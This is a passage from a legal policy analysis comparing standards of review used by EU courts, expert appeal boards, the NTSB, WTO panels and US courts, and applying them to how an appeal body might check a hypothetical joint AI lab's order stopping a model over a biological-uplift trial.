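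A challenge does not suspend the decision, so a company that needs relief sooner must ask for interim measures. It must show that its case has some apparent merit and that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment. The judge then weighs the company's interests against the others at stake. Because the company can claim compensation later, financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. Pfizer failed to get the ban on virginiamycin suspended in 1999, partly because public health took priority over its commercial interests.

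Interim measures would matter even more for a stopped AI model. The titanium dioxide litigation lasted from May 2020 to August 2025, and the first judgment alone took two and a half years. A pigment is still on sale after five years, but the lab's model would be obsolete. Even a much faster procedure could outlast the model's useful life, so the interim ruling might be the only one with any practical effect.

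### The joint lab under the EU test

If the joint lab's charter told its appeal body to follow the EU courts, the body would apply the five *Tetra Laval* questions to the details of the trial. It would check that 11 novices with the model and 4 without it actually succeeded, that the graders worked reliably, and that no other trial contradicted the result. It would then ask whether the authority had all the information it needed.

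The choice of comparison group could matter in the same way that density did for titanium dioxide. Suppose the 20 novices without the model had only the tools of 2021, and the authority never considered what they might have achieved with today's. If two more of them had succeeded with today's tools, the ratio would fall from 2.75 to 1.83, below the doubling that the authority requires. An appeal body could annul the finding for this omission without deciding how many would have succeeded. If the authority had tested the newer tools and explained why they made no difference, the appeal body would have to respect that judgment.

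If the charter allowed precaution, it would help the authority, because a trial that makes a doubling more likely than not is well above conjecture. An order based only on the authority's inability to "rule out" a dangerous level of ability would be more vulnerable, because no set of tests can exclude every danger and such a rule could stop almost any model. The authority would need data that made the danger plausible. If its own scientific panel had called the trial inconclusive, the authority could still stop the model, but it would have to justify disagreeing with the panel through reasoning of equal quality.

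Most of this would also hold under US hard-look review. Both tests punish an authority that leaves out an important factor, and both require it to give its reasons when it decides. The main differences lie elsewhere:

| | US hard-look review | EU manifest-error review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | Usually only the administrative record | Parties may add expert evidence about the facts as they stood when the authority decided |
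| Uncertain predictions | Strong deference at the frontiers of science | Deference, but the quality of the evidence matters more |
| Acting before proof | Depends on the statute | The precautionary principle allows it where scientific data support the fear |
| Keeping a flawed order in force | Remand without vacatur | Annulment, with the order's effects preserved for a limited time |

These different rules on evidence could decide a close case. Neither a US nor an EU court would normally consider the development side's later trial of 200 novices. But in an EU court, the development side could hire a statistician to reanalyse the data from the original forty and explain that the ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.05. A US court would usually consider that analysis only if someone had submitted it to the authority in time.

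## What standards do expert appeal boards and international tribunals use?

EU judges check complex technical assessments only for manifest error, mainly because they are not scientists. That reason is much weaker for an appeal body with its own technical experts, such as the internal boards of appeal at several EU agencies. Companies must usually appeal to these boards before they can go to court. For years it was unclear whether the boards should also check only for manifest error. *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 15 September 2022* observed that earlier cases had settled the powers of the boards for trade marks and plant varieties, but not those of the others.

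### A cable under the Channel

He was writing about Aquind, a British company that wanted to lay an electricity cable between England and France. In 2017 Aquind asked for an exemption from EU rules, including those on how a cable's owner may use its revenue. It had to show that the project was too risky for anyone to invest in without the exemption. The French and British regulators could not agree, so the decision passed to ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. ACER refused in June 2018. It accepted that Aquind met the other conditions, but not the one on risk, because it thought the cable might still qualify for financial support under the ordinary rules, and Aquind had not requested that support.

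Aquind appealed to ACER's board. The board heard five experts whom the company had invited and upheld the refusal three weeks later, as the General Court recounted in *Aquind v ACER* (2020). The board reasoned that the risk assessment was complex and that, like the EU courts, it should review such assessments only for manifest error.

The General Court annulled the decision of ACER's appeal board, and the Court of Justice agreed in March 2023. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, nothing in the legislation limited the board to checking for manifest errors. The EU created such boards to give companies a quick, inexpensive and specialised check on agencies' technical decisions. Members of ACER's board must have experience in the energy sector, so they could review the agency's technical and economic assessments in full.

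The Court of Justice gave another reason that does not depend on expertise. If the board looks only for manifest errors, and judges then look only for manifest errors in the board's decision, the result is a "limited review of a limited review". An assessment that was wrong but not absurd could then stand without anyone checking whether it was right. The joint lab may have no court above its appeal body, in which case the appeal would be the only chance for anyone outside the authority to check.

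Aquind won its argument for a full review but never received one. The board reopened the case in 2021, then ruled that it had lost jurisdiction because the United Kingdom had left the EU. Aquind sued for compensation, claiming lost profits of more than £130 million a year from transmission alone. The General Court (2025) refused, finding the board's mistake understandable because the legislation was unclear and the board, which decided the original appeal in two months, had little time. MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* reports that the company has appealed again.

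### Looking for errors without starting again

"Full review" could mean that a board examines every criticism in depth, or that it repeats the whole assessment. The General Court distinguished the two in two 2019 cases about ECHA's board of appeal. It used "intensity" for how closely the board examines a point and "scope" for which points it examines.

BASF Grenzach makes triclosan, an antibacterial used in cosmetics. In 2014 ECHA ordered the company to run more tests, including a study of rats' developing nervous systems and a test of how quickly the chemical breaks down in cold water. The company argued that ECHA's appeal board should have reassessed the science itself, using the latest data, to decide whether the order was still justified. The EU's trade mark boards decide appeals in roughly that way.

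In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA*, the General Court (2019) held that ECHA's Board of Appeal must do more than look for manifest errors. At least one of its members must have a technical qualification and substantial experience in assessing chemical risks. But the board considers only whether the appellant's arguments reveal an error, so the company had to show what was wrong with the assessment rather than just argue that the result should have been different.

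The General Court gave several reasons for this narrower scope. The two sides present arguments and evidence to the board, which does not run an investigation like the one that produced the order. National experts had drafted the order and the member states had agreed on it, so a new assessment by the board would bypass both. An appeal also suspends the order automatically, and repeating the full assessment would further delay the studies needed to show whether the chemical is dangerous.

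The General Court also distinguished trade mark applications, which a board can sensibly decide again, from orders, whose recipients need protection only from mistakes. This distinction is less convincing, because a company under an order may have more to lose than one applying for a trade mark. The concern about delay is better founded. The triclosan appeal took two years and moved the test deadline from September 2016 to December 2018, although the company succeeded only in removing a request for information about effects on the heart and circulation.

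In *Germany v ECHA*, decided the same day, the board overruled part of a unanimous decision by experts from the member states, which would worry a joint lab's members. The experts had agreed to test how benpat, a rubber additive, breaks down in water and, if the results were inconclusive, in sediment. The board kept the water test but cancelled the sediment test, because benpat can bind to sediment so tightly that chemists cannot extract it, and ECHA had not shown a realistic chance of useful results.

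Germany objected that a majority of a three-member board could override experts from every member state, even if two of the three had no technical training. The General Court answered, in a judgment available on BAILII, that the board looks for errors and does not evaluate the chemical again, and that ECHA can appoint more members if appeals take too long. The first answer is better, because outside scientists can check an error that the board has to identify in writing. The second addresses workload, but a larger board could still have a majority without technical training.

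The General Court also limited what the board may do after it finds an error. The board can make a new decision itself or send the case back, but it must first consider whether deciding for itself would sideline the member states. Germany won on one point, the board's order that ECHA delete a statement that benpat accumulates in living things. The General Court ruled that the board could not order this because the statement had not affected the outcome.

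When Germany challenged the board's scientific assessment, the judges reviewed it only for manifest error. They thus gave the board the same deference they would have given ECHA if the case had gone straight to court.

Before a board like this, the joint lab's development side could argue that the authority had treated 11 successes against 4 as proof of a doubling, but it could not simply say that the result was too little evidence. A board member trained in statistics could then calculate the margin of error and decide whether the authority had claimed too much. A court applying the manifest-error test would ask only whether the authority's reading was plausible.

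### Grounding a pilot

US aviation law gives an expert appeal body more power over the facts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, and the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency best known for investigating crashes. By law, at least three of its five members must have expertise in a field such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction. An NTSB law judge hears the witnesses, and either side can then appeal the judge's decision to the board members. The FAA has to prove its allegations, whereas before ECHA's board the appellant has to show an error.

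Under the US Code (2009), the NTSB was "not bound by findings of fact" made by the FAA. It was bound by the FAA's interpretations of the law and its published guidance on penalties, unless these were arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. US courts do almost the reverse after *Loper Bright*, deferring to agencies on facts and deciding the law for themselves. The NTSB's standard suited it quite well because it has expertise in aviation but did not write the FAA's rules.

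Congress changed the arrangement in the Pilot's Bill of Rights of 2012. An amendment note reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, shows that Congress deleted the duty to follow the FAA's interpretations and penalty guidance. The act also made three changes to procedure:

- The FAA must normally tell pilots that it is investigating them and give them access to air traffic data.
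- The NTSB must follow the federal rules of evidence where practicable.
- Pilots may take an NTSB decision to a federal district court for "full independent review".

Pilots can still go to an appeals court instead. Under the US Code (2019), the court must accept the NTSB's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The FAA can also seek review there, but only of decisions it believes will significantly harm its work. Either side has 60 days to go to court, under a rule reproduced by Casemine (2016).

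An ordinary appeal to the NTSB suspends the FAA's order. In an emergency, the FAA can make an order take effect at once. According to a copy of the statute on OMB.report, the FAA then need not hear the pilot first. Much shorter deadlines apply under the statute and the NTSB's rules:

| Step in an emergency case | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pilot challenges the claim that there is an emergency | 48 hours after receiving the order |
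| Law judge rules on that challenge | 5 days after the NTSB receives it |
| Pilot appeals against the order itself | 10 days after the FAA serves it |
| Law judge holds the hearing | 30 days after the NTSB receives the appeal |
| NTSB makes its final decision | 60 days after the pilot files the appeal |

Under the NTSB rule reproduced by FindLaw, the judge makes the five-day ruling without a hearing and assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge decides only whether, on those facts, suspending the order during the appeal would be likely to compromise aviation safety. Under the NTSB's *Practice and procedures* (2003), the pilot cannot appeal this ruling to the NTSB's members, though the members may later comment on it for the benefit of future cases.

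Congress introduced this check in 2000, after the FAA grounded the aerobatic pilot Bob Hoover in the 1990s. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that none of the first 24 applicants obtained a stay, and called a stay "all but impossible" to get. Those figures cover only the first six months, but the rule itself makes success unlikely, because the judge must assume the allegations are true, and an allegation serious enough to justify revoking a certificate will usually describe a danger.

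If the joint lab copied this rule, the judge would assume at first that the model gives substantial uplift. The development side could still argue that an immediate halt was unnecessary, perhaps because training would not reach a dangerous stage for two months, but it could not dispute the trial until the main hearing. This would be reasonable if the main hearing took place within 30 days, but harsh if the case took as long as the triclosan appeal.

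### Beef and apples at the World Trade Organization

When one state challenges another's safety decision, scientists rarely decide the dispute. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels usually consist of three trade specialists, who consult outside experts when they need to. WTO members may restrict food imports to protect health, but must generally base the restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. Panels must make an "objective assessment" of the facts. In three disputes, the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, explained what this means for scientific evidence.

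In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities wanted panels to accept any reasonable scientific conclusion. The Appellate Body rejected that standard, and it also rejected fresh review because it considered panels poorly suited to it. It then checked whether the European studies addressed the specific risk at issue. The ban failed because the studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. The Appellate Body still let each government decide how much risk to accept and rely on a respected minority of scientists.

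The Europeans commissioned further research and kept the ban, and the dispute returned as *Continued Suspension* (2008). This time the panel consulted six scientists and relied heavily on the views of most of them. The Appellate Body held that the panel had gone too far, because a panel should not decide whether a risk assessment is correct. It should check that the science comes from a respected and qualified source and is methodologically sound, that the reasoning is coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.

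These checks can be demanding. *Australia – Apples* (2010) concerned Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand, which it feared would bring in pests and a bacterial disease called fire blight. Australia's experts had estimated the probability of each step by which an imported apple might infect a local tree. For events they called "negligible", they used a range from zero to one in a million and treated every value in it as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two million. That works out to about 50 predicted events for every 100 million apples imported, even if such events almost never happen.

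Australia argued that such expert judgments had only to fall within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. The Appellate Body accepted that test for the underlying science, but held that a panel could also examine the reasoning at each intermediate step and expect the experts to explain their judgments. Australia's assessment failed that examination. The Appellate Body allowed less deference on whether a milder restriction would have protected Australia well enough, and required the panel to reach its own conclusion.

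The joint lab's authority would face similar scrutiny if it estimated the chance of a real attack by multiplying the chances that a novice would make a plan, obtain materials and avoid detection. An appeal body could accept that nobody knows the exact figures and still find that most of the predicted harm resulted from using a convenient range of values.

### Killing whales for science

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applied a similar test in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). A 1946 convention lets states permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan's research programme had annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia argued that this was commercial whaling presented as research. Japan first wanted the court to intervene only if Japan's decisions were arbitrary or made in bad faith.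 By the end of the hearings, it had accepted a test from *Continued Suspension* that requires a decision to be supported by coherent reasoning and respectable science.

The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, an objective question on which Japan's own opinion was not decisive. Japan said it needed data on several species to study how they compete. Over seven seasons it killed about 3,600 minke whales but only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and it did not revise its aims or targets. The court also found little sign that Japan had seriously considered killing fewer whales or using non-lethal methods. By twelve votes to four, it ordered Japan to revoke its permits.

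The judges declined to adopt Australia's general definition of scientific research, to rule on whether the programme's aims were worthwhile, or to decide the case on officials' private motives. Judge Owada, dissenting, thought they had still gone too far because the convention left it mainly to the state that issued the permit to assess the research. But the majority's strongest evidence took little scientific expertise to evaluate, since comparing the catch targets with the actual catches was enough to show that the programme was not producing the data it supposedly needed.

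These four approaches would treat the joint lab's trial quite differently:

| Approach | What the appeal body would ask | If the authority's reading of the trial is reasonable but debatable |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA's board | Has the development side identified an error? | The finding stands unless the board is persuaded that the reading is wrong |
| NTSB | Has the authority proved substantial uplift? | The finding falls if the judge is not persuaded |
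| WTO panel | Do respectable science and coherent reasoning support the finding? | The finding stands, even if most scientists would disagree |
| International Court of Justice | Were the trial's design and conduct reasonable for its stated purpose? | The finding probably stands, unless the authority ignored obvious alternatives |

### What an expert board costs

Expertise justifies closer review only if the board has it. Krajewski argues in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* that lawyers should look beyond the formulas in judgments and consider how an appeal body's institutional setting affects its ability to form an independent view. That setting includes who is appointed. When ACER announced a new board, the members and alternates included a former General Court judge and two law professors. They may be excellent reviewers, but a board made up only of lawyers would have little reason to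 examine technical evidence more closely than a court does.

A specialised field may also have few experts without a stake in the dispute. In *Continued Suspension*, the Appellate Body faulted the panel for consulting two scientists who had worked on the international assessments that the Europeans were disputing. That work gave them useful experience but also compromised their impartiality. AI has the same problem, since many people who can judge a test of biological uplift have worked for a developer, a testing organisation or a government. If the joint lab excluded all of them, its board might have nobody who had run such a test.

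An expert board also duplicates work. In 2018 the registry of ECHA's board had nine staff, four of whom directly supported its appeal work. A joint lab would also need reviewers with access to a dangerous model. Adding another layer of specialists may not settle the dispute. In one case described by Judge Bea, a law judge held a hearing and reversed the FAA's emergency revocation of a 22-year-old pilot's certificate. The NTSB's members then reversed the law judge, and the pilot went to a federal appeals court.

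The harm from a slow appeal depends on whether the order stays in force in the meantime. ECHA's orders are suspended during an appeal, because the EU wanted to spare companies the cost of tests, and animals the suffering, until the board had ruled. A joint lab would need to keep the order in force so that training could not finish before the ruling, but then a slow board could make a mistaken order as harmful as a permanent one.

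A board is also a second target for capture. A member state that wanted training to resume could win over two members of a three-person board instead of influencing the safety authority, while a state that wanted a baseless stop to last would have to influence both bodies. Unless outsiders can also appeal when the authority clears a model, adding a board therefore helps the side that wants to continue training more than the side that wants to stop it.

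States can also disable an appeal body without capturing it. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, including by reviewing panels' factual findings, and blocked new appointments. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals. The joint lab's charter could prevent this by letting board members serve until their replacements take office.

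### A board for states that distrust one another

ECHA's board is the best starting point for such a lab. The lab's own board would have mostly technical members, who would examine the development side's specific criticisms closely without repeating the whole assessment. If they found an error that mattered, they would normally send the finding back to the authority with instructions. The lab should not copy ECHA's automatic suspension of orders, and it should replace ECHA's slow procedure with a time limit close to the NTSB's 60 days.

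The main reason for this choice is distrust between states. A state that suspects the authority of serving a rival will not be satisfied with a test that any plausible finding can pass. It will also be reluctant to let three other people decide afresh whether the model is dangerous, because the rival may have influenced them too. Requiring the board to name an error makes both kinds of influence easier to detect. For example, scientists from every member state can check a claim that the graders knew which novices had used the model, but they cannot check a statement that the board was not persuaded.

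To make the board harder to control, the charter could establish a list of perhaps twelve specialists whom all the members accept. The authority and the development side could each strike some names, and the lab could choose the panel by lot from the rest. Former developers could serve if they had no current financial interest and had not worked on the model or the trial.

WTO panels defer partly out of respect for each government's right to decide how much risk its own people should bear. The joint lab's authority belongs to all the members, so an appeal body that examined the evidence more closely would not be overriding one state's choice for its own territory. Supporters of the WTO approach could still argue that sovereign states have already accepted its test, and that generalists who check reasoning are less likely to replace one expert guess with another. The WTO approach would make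 more sense if the members could not find enough independent specialists.

Others would prefer the NTSB approach, in which the authority has to prove its case. A captured authority can hide bias in choices that are hard to call errors, such as how hard testers try to draw out the model's capabilities or which novices they recruit. A judge who hears the testers in person and decides the facts afresh has a better chance of correcting the result. But whoever controls such a judge also controls the outcome, so the members would fight even harder over appointments.

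The weakest point of the ECHA approach is that it assumes experts can agree on what counts as an error. Chemists have published methods for testing how a substance breaks down in water, which a board can compare a study with, but AI testers have no settled protocol for measuring uplift. Until they have one, one board might treat the choice of 2021 tools for the comparison group as a mistake, while another might treat it as a judgment for the authority. The members could reduce the problem by agreeing, before training starts, on a test protocol that the board could compare the trial with.

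## Does the standard of review change who wins?

Drafters of the joint lab's charter would want to know how many appeal outcomes their choice of standard is likely to change. The best evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have counted how often agencies win in court under different standards. Some found gaps in win rates of almost 40 percentage points between standards, and others found hardly any difference.

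### Large gaps and small ones

Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, collected published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited Chevron and reviewed an agency's reading of its own statute. They found 1,558 such readings, of which the courts accepted 71%. The rate depended heavily on the standard the judges applied. Barnett and Walker compared their results with an earlier study of the Supreme Court by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer:

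| Standard applied | Agency wins, appeals courts | Agency wins, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron deference | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Skidmore | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| Fresh review | 38.5% | 66.0% |

The standard seems to matter much less in the Supreme Court. Barnett and Walker suggest that Chevron served mainly to constrain the lower courts, since the justices often ignored it themselves.

Zaring (2010), in *Reasonable Agencies*, concluded that the standard makes little difference in any court. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, he examined 226 cases in which courts reviewed agencies' factual findings, and found that the courts upheld about 70% under both the substantial evidence test and the arbitrary-or-capricious test. He then pooled his cases with those of more than a dozen other studies, for a total of 5,081, and again found a rate of about 70% regardless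 of the doctrine. Zaring would replace the separate tests with a single question, whether the agency acted reasonably. Richard Pierce had used earlier studies to reach a similar conclusion about outcomes, but Barnett and Walker point out that only one of those studies had figures on fresh review, and it covered only the Supreme Court.

The largest count found the least evidence that the standard of review changes who wins. For *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to search about 500,000 federal decisions going back to 1875, identify some 28,000 in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute, and classify who won each one. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60% of the time before 1937, between 1938 and 1983, and under Chevron. Stiglitz then compared cases from shorter periods on either side of the 1984 Chevron decision, in some tests following the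 same judges and agencies. All but one of these comparisons for the appeals courts ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in how often agencies won. Five points is roughly the average difference between two randomly chosen federal circuits.

His method may understate a real effect, because the models sometimes mislabel the winner. If they mislabeled one case in six both before and after Chevron, a true difference of 7.5 points would look like one of five. Even 7.5 points would be far smaller than the gaps Barnett and Walker found.

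Simple before-and-after comparisons also depend on the years chosen. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that appeals courts affirmed 61% of agency decisions in 1975, 76% in 1984, 81% in 1985 and 76% in 1988. Most of the increase had happened by 1984, the year Chevron was decided.

### Agencies' record since Loper Bright

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reviewed lower federal court decisions that cited the ruling in the first six months after it ended Chevron deference. Courts fully upheld new rules in 6 decisions and blocked them or sent them back in 31, though Craig adds that many of the new rules would have been vulnerable even under Chevron. Agencies did much better with orders, which include permits and enforcement actions, and won 54 of 76 cases. A stop order against one AI model is more like these orders than a general rule.

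Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, covered the first 14 months for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation. In 91 cases, courts accepted the agency's reading 52 times, or 57%. The results differed sharply with the route the court took:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
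| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

In 15 of the last 49 cases, the court considered the *Skidmore* factors, such as how thoroughly the agency had reasoned. Agencies won 8 of those 15 cases (53%) and 19 of the other 34 (56%), so considering the factors made no visible difference to how often agencies won.

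Whether 57% is a fall depends on the comparison. It is 14 points below Barnett and Walker's overall figure but almost the same as Stiglitz's long-run average of 58% for the appeals courts. Goodwin and Holm compare it with rates above 70% under Chevron and call the decrease significant. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) replies that a lower rate would be expected if judges had begun correcting agencies that exceeded their powers. In January 2026, a Justice Department attorney said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026).

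### Did the standard produce the result?

Judges have some freedom to choose the standard, and they may choose it after deciding who should win. A judge who disagrees with an agency can call the statute clear, and one who agrees can find that Congress gave the agency discretion. Goodwin and Holm's table is consistent with this, with agencies winning 21% of cases where the court found the statute clear and 89% where it found discretion. Barnett and Walker found a similar split under Chevron, where agencies won 39% of the disputes that courts resolved at the first step, by finding the statute clear, and 94% of those that reached the second step.

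Barnett and Walker's sample adds to the problem because it contains only decisions that cited Chevron. A court that cited Chevron and then applied fresh review had often already refused the agency the deference it wanted, so the 38.5% figure may come from rulings that were unusually unfavorable to agencies. Barnett and Walker acknowledge that their data cannot show that the standard caused the result. Stiglitz avoided the sampling problem by selecting cases by subject matter, whichever standard they cited.

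Appellants choose too, because they rarely pay for an appeal they expect to lose. Suppose an authority issues 100 stop orders, and developers appeal only when they have at least a 30% chance of winning:

| Orders | Developer's chance under fresh review | Developer's chance under deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 strong | 10% | 0% |
| 30 doubtful | 40% | 10% |
| 10 weak | 80% | 50% |

Under fresh review, developers appeal the 40 doubtful and weak orders and win 20. Under deferential review, they appeal only the 10 weak ones and win 5. The authority wins half the appeals either way, but four times as many orders are overturned under fresh review. If developers appealed every order, the authority would win 74% of appeals under fresh review and 92% under deferential review.

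Stiglitz thinks this selection is weaker for government decisions than for private lawsuits, which the parties usually settle unless the outcome is uncertain. Major regulations cost industries so much that somebody nearly always sues, and agencies seldom withdraw a finished rule to avoid a case. He cites a former head of the EPA who reported that 80% of its rules over ten years had led to litigation, but acknowledges that a later count suggests a lower rate. Selection can still have a large effect if the share of unchallenged decisions changes. Stiglitz calculated that if 25% of potential cases had gone unlitigated before an earlier turn towards deference, in 1937, and 40% after it, the true effect of that turn could be anywhere from a gain of 11 points for agencies to a loss of 14.

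At the joint lab, a stopped training run might be so valuable that the development side would appeal every order. That would remove most of this distortion, but the figures would still omit orders the authority never issued because it expected to lose.

### Bolder decisions under deference

An authority may also change its decisions to suit the standard. Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* describes a survey of 128 officials who draft US regulations. They thought a rule was more likely to survive under Chevron deference. They also said, to a somewhat lesser extent, that their agencies interpreted statutes more aggressively when they expected that deference.

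Stiglitz uses a simple model to show how this can hide the effect of a standard. An agency chooses how bold a position to take, from 0 to 1, and each judge rejects anything beyond a personal limit. If the judges' limits are spread evenly over that range, a position of boldness *x* survives with probability 1 − *x*. The agency gains *x* if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected gain is *x*(1 − *x*), which is greatest at 0.5, where the agency wins half its cases.

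Now suppose that deference makes every judge accept positions up to 0.2 beyond that personal limit. An agency that stayed at 0.5 would win 70% of its cases. But its expected gain is now *x*(1.2 − *x*), which is greatest at 0.6, where it wins 60%. A comparison of win rates would show a rise of only 10 points, from 50% to 60%, and so understate the effect of deference, because the agency gave up another 10 points to take a bolder position. The joint lab's authority might likewise respond to deference by stopping models that improve novices' success by 50%, instead of waiting for a doubling.

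Stiglitz doubts that such behaviour explains his own results, because he found little change even in the first five years after Chevron, when agencies had probably not fully adjusted.

### Who sits on the panel

Judges' politics can affect outcomes under any standard. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, report that Republican appointees are significantly more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Democratic appointees do the reverse. The pattern appears when judges interpret statutes and when they review facts and policy for arbitrariness. It is strongest in appeals courts when presidents of the same party appointed all the judges on a panel.

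Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* (2026) covers appeals court rulings on the National Labor Relations Board since March 2021. The board won 81% of cases before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees, 70% before panels with a majority of Republican appointees, and 62% before panels made up entirely of Republican appointees.

In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Miles and Sunstein expressed "grave doubts" that hard-look review works as a neutral safeguard against agencies' errors and biases, and saw a case for softening it. The law professor Peter Strauss replied in *Overseers or the Deciders* that their evidence seems more useful for confirming a fact of human nature than for criticising the doctrine. Softer review would give judges fewer chances to act on their politics, but it would also weaken the check on the agency's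 politics.

### Does strict review make authorities slow?

A challenger who wins in court may still not get a different decision, because the authority can often reach the same one again. Schuck and Elliott found that challengers obtained major changes after about 40% of remands, so a successful appeal often did more than delay the decision.

Strict review may also affect decisions that nobody appeals. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that it had helped to "ossify" US rulemaking. An agency cannot know which objection a court will accept, so it tries to answer them all. Each rule then takes more staff, studies and time, so the agency attempts fewer rules, leaves outdated ones in place or issues informal guidance instead. At the joint lab, an authority that expected strict review might delay a stop order until its file seemed safe from challenge, and the model would continue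 training in the meantime.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested McGarity's claim against decades of federal rulemaking records. They found that agencies still issued large numbers of rules, often fairly quickly, and saw little sign of general paralysis. Their results weigh against the broad version of the claim, but a count of finished rules leaves out rules that agencies abandoned or never began. It can also hide long delays to the few most contested rules. A stop order on an expensive model would be more like those rules than like a routine regulation.

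Critics of deference have the opposite worry, that agencies will change course whenever they like. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts relied on this concern. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) checked it against two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed those positions.

Matthew Stephenson argued in a 2006 article on hard-look review as "costly signaling" that the burden McGarity deplored can be useful. In his model, the agency knows how valuable a regulation is, but the court does not and cannot fully evaluate the technical explanation. If a thorough explanation takes a lot of work, the agency will provide one only for regulations it values highly, so the court learns something about the regulation's value to the agency from the effort alone. Suppose a full justification for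 stopping an AI model would take the joint lab's authority three months of staff time. The authority would let the AI model continue if it thought a stop only slightly useful, so an appeal body that received the full justification would know that the authority took the threat seriously, even if the body could not follow the statistics.

The signal shows how much the authority wants the stop, not whether the authority is right. A captured authority might want a baseless stop just as badly. The signal also has to take real effort to produce, and a language model that drafts hundreds of pages overnight could make a long explanation almost effortless. New trials would remain a better signal because they still take time and money. But stricter demands also deter some justified stops, and Stephenson's court has to weigh that loss against what it learns.

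### A body with only a few appeals

The joint lab could not settle these questions from its own record. If its appeal body heard five cases and upheld the authority in four, a standard 95% confidence interval for the authority's underlying win rate would run from about 28% to 99%. Reliably telling a 60% win rate from a 75% one would take about 150 appeals under each standard, or 300 in total, which would take 60 years at five appeals a year.

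It is also unclear how far the US results would apply to a specialist board. Stiglitz suggests that judges defer in practice, whatever the doctrine requires, because they are generalists with too many cases and too few staff. A specialist board with a few appeals a year would have the time and knowledge to check everything. An instruction in its charter to defer might therefore limit its review more than the same instruction limits a busy court's, or the board might ignore the instruction and redo the analysis. Its membership would also matter more, because one panel could decide most of the important cases in a model's lifetime.

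The lab could learn more from an experiment that US courts cannot easily run. Before adopting a standard, it could prepare a dozen mock files on invented models, plant errors in some of the trials, and randomly assign panels to review the files afresh or with deference. If both groups caught the same errors and upheld the same orders, the drafters could worry less about the standard's wording and more about whom they appoint. The test would show how panels decide, but not how a real authority would change its behaviour in anticipation of review.

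## Which parts of an AI capability finding can an appeal body check?

An appeal body can apply its standard of review only to evidence it can check. Anyone can check a count of 11 successes against 4, but few people could judge whether testers drew out everything a model can do. AI developers' own findings contain both kinds of evidence and show how much of the result depends on each.

### How developers reach a finding

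Developers mostly combine three kinds of evidence. Automated benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. Human uplift trials, like the joint lab's, compare people with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through the core steps of a simulated biological attack. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it is. Senior staff then weigh the results and decide.

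The evidence for a capability finding is often mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview against its "CB-2" threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), gives some of the results. The model scored 57% on virology questions that include images, compared with 22% for experts. In an uplift trial, volunteers who used it to write virology protocols made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Opus 4.6, but none of them produced a complete protocol. Volunteers who used the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, so chance may explain part of the difference between models.

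Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, the model tended to over-engineer experiments and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. An appeal body could confirm the 57% figure in an afternoon, but it would find it much harder to decide whether Anthropic was right to trust its graders' impressions over a benchmark on which the model easily beat the experts.

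The evidence on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, raises the same difficulty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards closely, quotes a trial in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that nobody knows what higher number would have changed the finding. Without that number, an appeal body could not tell whether 15 days was close to the threshold or far from it.

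### When a developer cannot rule it out

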